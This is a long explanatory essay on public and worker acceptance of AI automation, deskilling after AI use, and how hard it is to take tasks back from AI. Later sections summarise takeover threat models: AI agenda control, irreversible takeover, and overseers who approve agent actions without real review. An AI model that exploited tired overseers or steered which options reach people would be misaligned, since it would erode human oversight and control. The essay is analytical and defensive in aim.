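| Workers don't want automation | "Red light": proceed with caution | Low priority |

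A better model changes the experts' ratings but not necessarily the workers' wishes. It therefore moves tasks from the right-hand column to the left, some into the green-light zone and others into the red-light zone. Some tasks that nobody had to argue about in 2025, because AI couldn't do them, will become tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep.

There is some reason to expect many of these. Workers in WORKBank were less keen to automate a task if they enjoyed it (a correlation of −0.28) or thought automating it might put them out of a job (−0.22). *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks and found that workers more often associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness and contact with other people. The study estimated exposure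 from patents, so its estimates are forecasts of where AI will be used and could be wrong about particular tasks.

The zones reflect only the views of workers and experts. A bookkeeper might enjoy a task in the red-light zone that her client would gladly have automated so that it was done overnight. An employer can expect staff to resist automating a task with this label, but the label doesn't establish that a person should do it.

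### Five qualities that predict acceptability

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some uses of AI acceptable and others not. Their 589 US participants each considered 12 uses from a list of 100. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) and rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

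The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses when the researchers predicted each use from a formula fitted to the other 99. But the same people ticked the boxes and gave the ratings, so somebody who disliked a use may have ticked every fault. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 46.6%, which is still large and is a fairer estimate of how much the perceived qualities explain.

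For the 40 uses by organisations, the fitted formula was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality's value is the share of participants who ticked it. For AI that sets criminal sentences without human review, the shares were 0.91, 0.20, 0.39, 0.50 and 0.62, which give a calculated rating of 1.83. The actual rating was 1.85.

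The formula can also roughly estimate how much of an objection would remain if AI performed better. If nobody thought AI sentencing was risky, the predicted rating would rise to 3.32, still below the neutral point of 4. If nobody thought it reduced accountability either, the rating would be 3.93. The remaining objection comes mostly from people seeing AI sentencing as dishonest and unnatural. The formula is based on correlations, so these figures shouldn't be taken too literally. Someone who became convinced that AI sentencing was safe might also start to find it less unnatural.

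An organisation can address two of these qualities without changing the AI. It can reduce dishonesty by disclosing what the AI did, and restore accountability by naming a person who approves the result. The human-preferred category requires both, so it may resolve some objections that better AI alone would not. I doubt that either measure would do much about unnaturalness.

### The same words under a human name

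Experiments with labels come closer to showing what people object to than surveys, which record only what people think they would object to. In these experiments, participants read the same text, and only the supposed author changes.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote replies to people who described an emotional situation. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who believed it came from AI. The difference appeared mainly when replies expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that AI had helped the supposed human author also rated the reply lower.

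Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, so the effect persisted with the newer model. The penalty for suspected AI help was not statistically significant in this smaller sample.

So a human label adds value, but better wording can outweigh it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between truthfully labelled human and AI replies. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57–62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these replies made them feel more heard. This was also true when participants wrote about their own lives.

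These results call for some caution because participants rated only the replies they had chosen, and strangers wrote the human ones. In three of the studies, those strangers were students or online workers. In the fourth, which used human replies selected for their quality, including some by trained crisis responders, the AI's lead was much smaller. The studies didn't compare AI with people the participants knew, such as a sister or a parish priest.

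The label experiments support having an employee write the insurer's condolence letter. They also suggest that an AI letter with a manager's name on it might comfort a family more than one labelled as AI-written, which could tempt the insurer to hide the AI's role. That comfort would depend on deceiving the family, and it might not last if they became suspicious.

### Do people act on what they say?

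Moral opinions about AI predict some behaviour. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans, in which between 6% and 44% opposed the use of AI outright, depending on the application. Most opponents said their view didn't depend on the consequences. The researchers invited participants back after 75 and 573 days for a task in which using AI would help them. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used the AI 42% less.

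That study suggests that classifying objections by asking people for their reasons can be misleading. People with moral objections typically gave practical reasons, such as doubts about how well AI works. An insurer that took those answers at face value would record the objection as performance-based and improve the system, but its members would be no happier. Asking whether they would accept an AI that never made a mistake is a better test, though the question is hypothetical.

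Moral opposition also seemed to reflect a general attitude to AI more than separate judgements about each application. If the insurer surveys its members about automated appeals, their answers may therefore partly reflect how they feel about AI in general.

Other evidence suggests that people use AI where surveys would predict refusal. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%. Nearly four in five applicants offered a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

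eWeek reports that applicants found the AI interviewer significantly less natural but could book an interview with it sooner. Someone who needs a job may well put up with an odd conversation to be interviewed a few days earlier, so applicants didn't necessarily prefer talking to a machine.

Religion is an even sharper case. Clergy had the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's survey, yet religious chatbots are popular. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) suggests that resistance and openness can coexist among religious people, and that some features of religiosity may produce both. Another, simpler explanation may be that the survey question covered the whole occupation, so it couldn't record that a believer would ask a chatbot what a verse means but still want a priest at the funeral.

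Surveys about hypothetical AI seem fairly good for identifying who will be reluctant to use it, but poor for predicting how many people will refuse a convenient service. An organisation has to run a trial to estimate that number.

### Is acceptance growing?

People accept AI more for uses they have more experience with. Across the uses that Eriksson and colleagues studied, average experience and average acceptability had a correlation of about 0.7. Experience may increase acceptance, or people may try only the uses they already accept. The correlation fits both explanations equally well, and the study can't distinguish between them because it surveyed people only once.

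Little evidence tracks opinion from year to year, and what exists doesn't suggest that people are growing more comfortable with AI. AllMind AI's *'I don't need help'* cites a Gallup survey of 23,717 employed US adults in February 2026, in which 18% thought new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Adoption also rose over that period, with about 30% of workers using AI frequently, so use and fear can evidently grow together. But a person might expect to lose their job to AI without thinking it wrong for AI to do that job, or think it wrong without expecting it to happen.

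Researchers would have to repeat Friis and Riley's questions every year or two to learn whether the share of occupations considered off-limits to automation is shrinking from 12%. Until they do, a company that justifies automation by saying that public acceptance is growing won't have the data to support that claim.

### Should acceptance move the boundary?

Suppose acceptance does change, and somebody can measure it. Whether the category of a task should change with it is a separate question. The view that it should depends on five premises:

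1. People have a claim to shape how organisations treat them.
2. What people accept is good evidence of what they want.
3. The people whose acceptance counts are the people affected.
4. When those people disagree, there is a fair way to settle it.
5. Their objections concern the task and are not a way of protecting somebody's income.

People have a strong claim to choose how they are treated when the decision mainly affects them. If an adult wants to discuss her insomnia with a chatbot, others need a good reason to stop her, and strangers' disgust isn't one. The claim is weaker when the result also affects other people, as a criminal sentence does, or when parents accept a robot carer for a child who can't make the choice.

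**Acceptance is a much less certain guide to what people want**, because preferences adapt to what is on offer. Suppose a bank replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, and three years later a survey finds that 80% of customers are satisfied. Some have discovered that the chatbot is better, but others have forgotten what the telephone line was like or have stopped expecting an alternative. If the bank used the survey to justify closing the line, it would be citing an effect of that decision as a reason for it.

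Preferences can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants tended to choose human replies but then rated the AI ones higher. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since someone who avoids therapy because he distrusts psychologists may be missing something that would help him. This seems right, and it justifies offering people a trial of the AI, but not removing the human option for their own good, because an organisation that saves money by removing it is badly placed to judge what is good for them.

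The best evidence comes from a real choice between options that are otherwise similar. If an insurer's members can have either a manager or an AI hear their appeal, at no cost and with the same wait, their choices show which they prefer. If the manager takes six weeks and the AI takes a minute, the choices mostly reflect how unwilling members are to wait. The same caution applies to the four in five applicants who took the AI interview.

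A general survey can hide the views of the people most affected by automation. Suppose 5% of adults claim a benefit, and 90% of them want a person to hear their appeals. If 60% of other adults are happy to automate the hearings, a survey of all adults will still show a 57.5% majority for automation. Friis and Riley's survey has this weakness for most of its occupations, since few of the 25 or so people who rated each one will have depended on it recently. Private services, such as insurers, can avoid the problem by letting each customer choose. For public decisions that have to follow one rule, it would be fairer to survey claimants separately and treat strong opposition among them as a reason to keep a person, whatever the majority thinks.

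Disagreement between workers and customers has no general solution, but they usually have claims to different things. Customers have a claim over how their cases are handled, and workers over their pay, their skills and what their days are like. An employer can often meet both, for example by automating the routine cases that customers want settled quickly and giving assessors the complicated ones, with their pay protected. But it can't always do so. If an illustrator wants to draw and the client wants only a cheap picture by noon, I don't see why the illustrator's enjoyment should bind the client. If the client is paying for that illustrator's own work, though, using AI without telling the client breaches their agreement.

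Moral arguments against automation can protect incomes, and there is some evidence that they may do so unequally. Friis and Riley found that occupations facing public resistance to AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Organisations that simply followed public feeling would protect some well-paid workers while automating the jobs of others. Friis and Riley expect this to reinforce economic and racial inequality but partly reduce inequality between men and women.

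The finding doesn't show that the objections are insincere. The public gave the ratings, and hardly any respondents can have been defending their own jobs. Childcare workers, who had the second-highest score, aren't known for their wealth. But respect for a profession may make its work seem more sacred than it is, and its members have an incentive to encourage that impression. It helps to ask whether an objector would still object if everyone now doing the job kept their income. If not, the objection is about livelihoods, a serious concern that redundancy terms and retraining address more directly than a rule that only people may do the work. AI vendors who say that the public will soon change its mind deserve the same suspicion, because they are also protecting an income.

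A change in public acceptance is a good reason to reclassify a task if the people affected have made a real choice, the consequences fall mainly on them, and no other principle reserves the task for humans. It is a weak reason to reclassify sentencing or exams, where the reason for requiring a person never depended on public approval.

### When objections are a practical constraint

Organisations often respond to public feeling because people who object can make a system fail. Customers leave, staff work around the tool, and voters press for a ban. An objection can make a task hard to automate in practice even when it is a weak reason against automating it, or the reverse.

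| Who objects | Weight as a reason | Weight as a practical constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimants who want a person to hear them | Strong, since the decision is about them | Weak, since they can't go elsewhere |
| Bank customers who dislike chatbots | Moderate, since they can change banks | Strong if many of them leave |
| Staff who fear for their jobs | Strong on pay and redundancy, weaker on who should do the task | Strong, since the system relies on them |
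| People who never deal with the organisation | Weak, unless it exercises public power | Weak, until they persuade a legislature |

An organisation that responds only to practical constraints will listen to people who can cause trouble for it. Benefit claimants fare worst, because they have one of the strongest cases for dealing with a person and almost no way to insist on it. This is one good argument for making access to a person a legal right.

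Some workers actively resist their company's AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey in which the share was 44% among Gen Z workers. Some refused to use the company's tools or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. About 30% of those who admitted sabotage said their main motive was fear for their jobs. However, the survey also counted using unauthorised AI systems and putting company information into public ones as "sabotage", and these are security problems but hardly signs of opposition to AI.

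Deliberately bad work also corrupts the evidence for reclassifying a task. If assessors give the insurer's AI incomplete records, its error rate will look too high, and a manager may conclude that the task needs more human involvement. The error rate will look too low if assessors don't report the AI's mistakes for fear of seeming obstructive. An insurer that wants accurate figures should tell staff what will happen to their jobs before it starts the trial.

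When an organisation keeps a person on a task only because of a practical constraint, such as the risk of losing customers, it should record that reason. Otherwise people come to assume that the work needs a human, and nobody revisits the decision when customers change their minds. A practical constraint also justifies less than a right to a human decision does, because it may only require introducing automation more slowly or explaining it better.

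### Moving people instead of the task

Where people can choose individually, a whole task doesn't have to change category at once. The insurer could let members choose an AI or a human to hear their appeal, with the same wait for both, and let anyone who loses an AI appeal appeal again to a manager. If 30% choose the AI in the first year and 60% in the third, more of the work moves to the AI while the remaining members still get a human. The share choosing the AI can fall just as easily if a scandal makes members wary. The insurer should check that members who choose the AI understand the choice, and that their appeals don't go worse than similar ones heard by a manager.

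Keeping a human option costs more per case as fewer people want it. Suppose an insurer's human appeals team costs 200,000 a year however few cases it hears. Each appeal costs 100 if there are 2,000 a year but 1,000 if there are 200, and then someone in finance will propose closing the team. Closing a human service may be reasonable, after fair notice, if people have only an ordinary preference for it, such as wanting to speak to a person about a change of address. But when members appeal a refusal of medical treatment, those who still want a person have a claim that doesn't weaken because fewer people share it. The insurer could share a team with other insurers, or have the managers who hear appeals audit the AI's decisions between cases, which would also keep them in practice.

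## Can a task be taken back from AI?

The managers who hear appeals need to stay in practice because the insurer may one day want them to hear every appeal again. A court might forbid automated appeals, the AI might fail, or members might stop trusting it. Some automation has already been reversed. The UK Home Office dropped its visa-sorting tool in 2020, and California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver in 2023. People often worry that automation can't be reversed at all, but the more serious worry is that going back gets harder every year, until an organisation that wants to do it can't.

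### How the way back closes

Suppose the insurer automates 50,000 routine claims a month and keeps all its assessors for the first year. If the AI failed that year, the assessors could take over the next morning.

After that, the assessors see only unusual claims and slowly forget how to do the ordinary ones quickly. The insurer also hires fewer trainees, because they used to learn on ordinary claims. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls this the "skill pipeline problem" in software development. A junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would have been expected to start senior work in 2030–2035, so the shortage of senior developers appears years after the decision that caused it.

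Meanwhile the insurer rebuilds its other systems around the AI's speed and promises to pay hospitals within a minute. If a person needs 15 minutes for each claim, 50,000 claims a month would take 12,500 hours, or about 83 assessors working 150 hours each. The ten remaining assessors could settle only 6,000 of them. The insurer could hire another 73, but it would then spend more and settle claims more slowly than its competitors, and hospitals might prefer those competitors.

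Each step is reasonable when the insurer takes it, but the evidence for the steps is uneven. Most research concerns the loss of practice, while the claim about competitors rests mostly on economic theory. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much work to give people who are less productive than its AI. Giving them more work lowers output now but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. Workers can take that skill to another employer, so a competitor may benefit from the output the firm gave up. Competition makes firms invest less in skill when workers care little about how much skill a job builds. It can make firms invest more if workers care a lot, because a firm that can't offer higher pay can offer practice instead.

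### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators who once ran an industrial plant by hand get worse at timing their actions when they only watch a computer run it. An operator who takes over may overcorrect, making the process swing around its target, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own handling. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

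Knowledge fades too, since people remember what they use and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even a skilled operator needs time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to do this, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

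In one of her examples, operators at an automated plant resisted the change by switching the process back to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

Her paper is an argument built on other people's studies, and later work has refined it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact, but their awareness of the situation, ability to diagnose failures and judgment about what to do next declined. That decline is the greater concern for office work, where there is little manual skill to lose.

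### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

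The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since the margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of patients the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

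In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did *with* AI. This is also below the original 28.4%, which makes the result harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that lost skill in unaided work may have made AI look more helpful in earlier trials than it was. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether doctors can go back to working without AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages can't be compared with the Polish ones.

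| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI had gone |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI had gone |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is removed. That would make it easier to take a task back, but the trial doesn't establish this. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall of almost five percentage points. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in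 that phase.

Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. One contested study isn't enough to show that AI erodes doctors' skills, but it is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI.

### Learning with AI at hand

Experiments on learning are better controlled, but most of them last less than an hour. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on finding errors in code. That is the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

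How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. Developers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood averaged 86%. But the developers chose their own methods, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. Participants solved eleven fraction problems with or without an AI that knew the answers, and then the researchers removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. The gap was 17 points in a first version of the experiment,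 but the researchers' exclusion method had probably left more weak participants in the AI group.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), however, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains without it.

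None of these experiments shows what five years of daily AI use does to an assessor. They are more informative about her replacement, who learns the job with AI from the first day. *AI as Teammate* (2026) treats the loss of an existing skill as the easiest kind of harm to reverse, in principle, because the person can start practising again. Someone who never learned the skill can't recover it that way. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, one participant said "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT", although others described gaining new skills. An insurer that wants to take the task back from AI after two years can probably retrain its old assessors. After fifteen years it may have to train people from scratch, with few colleagues left who can teach them.

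### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that keeping people as overseers does not avoid this problem. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission, so users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

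The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

This is a plausible extension of Bainbridge, but the evidence is indirect. It consists largely of studies of people using AI for their own work, older research on automation, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. No study in the paper tests a group of overseers at the start and end of a year. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential".

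Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it applies mostly to agents that ask for permission at every step. The bank's manager, who gets one finished assessment with the accounts attached, is more like someone using a search engine.

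### Measuring the loss of control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), a team at RAND, tried to express the one-way movement mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

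A lending committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If the bank gives two of the seats to AI systems, only one of the ten is still entirely human. The three remaining people hold a majority, but they can now decide without an AI vote only if they are unanimous. Someone who checked only for a human majority would miss this change.

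Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, the second route, people can lose their places without AI taking them. The third route is agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide, as it did for the recruiter who saw only the top twenty applicants. The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would fit that description of concentrated power as well as an AI would, so the coalition's composition matters as much as its size.

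In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why an AI takeover might be irreversible. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. An insurer that wants to take claims handling back from AI does not face the first problem, but it does face the other two.

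The most practical proposal is to measure "reversibility capacity", the RAND report's term for whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which examine what happens to human decisions when an organisation deploys a new model. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is the weakest of these signs because it also falls when the AI improves.

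The RAND report's concern about "gradual disempowerment" echoes a 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI supplies both instead, these institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people could lose influence over all of them without any AI seizing power. The argument concerns whole societies, and bargaining power more than skill. People who could still do every job might have little influence if nobody needed their work. The evidence on endoscopists and programmers therefore barely tests this argument.

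### What Klarna took back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the usual example of a firm that reversed course. It had replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, cut staff and paused hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the cost-cutting had gone too far, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person, starting with a pilot of two agents who worked remotely and chose their own hours.

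Klarna kept using the AI, though. By November 2025 Siemiatkowski claimed that it did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year (GPA, 2025, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*). He told Big Technology that it was also handling more complex requests. In February 2026 he said that a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). The reversal is modest, because that is a share of a much smaller workforce. Klarna reported in the same month that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022.

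Klarna restored a human option without taking the task back from AI. The company paid for people again because it thought customers valued them, which counts against the claim that reverting always puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Siemiatkowski told CX Dive that satisfaction with the new agents is "through the roof", although he has an interest in saying so.

Reverting was also unusually easy for Klarna. It still had a few thousand outsourced human agents when it announced the change, and many people can learn to answer questions about a late payment within weeks. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists could not restore human work as quickly, because radiologists take years to train.

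### Skills worth losing

Some skills should disappear, as hammering holes in rock did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares the thin evidence for deskilling with the record of earlier technologies, which mostly counts against it, and notes that a person working with an AI is often more capable than the person was before. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed people from raw calculation to work on bookkeeping and tax strategy. They also expect that, as AI coding tools spread, remembering exact syntax will matter less than designing the whole system.

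Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again, but it is easy to misjudge which skills those are. A claims assessor can do without her typing speed, but her sign-off on a refusal is worthless if she can't read a medical record and notice that the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. She may have learned to do that by reading thousands of dull claims.

How the insurer should prepare for an AI failure depends on whether the task can be interrupted. Bainbridge advised that plants shut down automatically whenever that was simple and cheap. Appointment reminders can stop for a week, so the insurer doesn't need anyone who remembers how to send them by hand. Payments for urgent treatment can't stop, so it has to keep either people who can do the work or a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults.

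### The price of keeping a way back

Regular practice without AI is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Such practice takes time and sometimes lowers quality. If assessors get 3% of claims wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong, 500 practice claims a month lead to ten extra errors. The insurer can avoid most of them by running the AI on each practice claim after the assessor has recorded an answer, and rechecking the claims where they disagree. This also gives the assessor feedback.

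No one knows how much practice is enough. In the Polish study, nearly half of the examinations in the second period were unaided, which is far more practice than any insurer would schedule. If the fall in detection was real, that practice didn't prevent it. Perhaps the doctors had lost the habit of concentrating rather than the skill, which would fit the Norwegian result, but neither study tested this.

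Practice also has to involve thinking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's later unaided performance was more closely associated with how much reasoning they had done themselves than with how often they had asked for help. A quota on AI requests would therefore limit the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues list better rules that institutions already use, such as requiring trainees to complete a minimum number of unaided cases before they get access to AI. The oil company Shell has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

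Retaining staff costs more. Suppose ten assessors each spend a tenth of their time on unaided claims, at a total cost of one salary, say $80,000 a year. If a month without the AI would cost the insurer an extra $2 million unless it had practised staff, the arrangement pays for itself if such failures happen more than once in 25 years. The insurer will find it hard to know whether they are that frequent, because even ten years without a failure are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

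Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of taking over. In the model by Singh and colleagues, however, a firm has less reason to pay for a human fallback as its AI becomes more reliable, and investment in skill can peak when the AI is only moderately reliable. Both can be right, because a firm that bears only its own losses will cut training while patients or borrowers still need it. For tasks where outsiders would suffer most from a failure, a regulator may therefore have to require the training. A rule that reserves a task for people, like the Illinois therapy law, keeps them in practice as a by-product.

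Drills show whether the practice works. The insurer could switch the AI off for one region for a day, then count how many claims its staff settled and how many they got wrong. Some payments would be late, so it should start on a quiet day and exclude urgent claims from the first drill. Staff can't rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching them general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

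The written plan for returning to human assessors is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to neglect. It should specify who can order the change, which staff would do the work, and how they would get the original documents if the AI's summaries were unavailable. Since ten assessors can settle only 6,000 of the 50,000 monthly claims, it also has to specify which claims they take first and what happens to the rest. The insurer might pay small claims automatically under fixed rules and tell hospitals in advance that others will take longer. Its contracts have to allow for these delays, because if they promise payment within a minute, the insurer will be in breach on the first day of the switch. The plan will go out of date whenever the insurer replaces its claims software or an experienced assessor leaves, so the insurer should run a drill after either.
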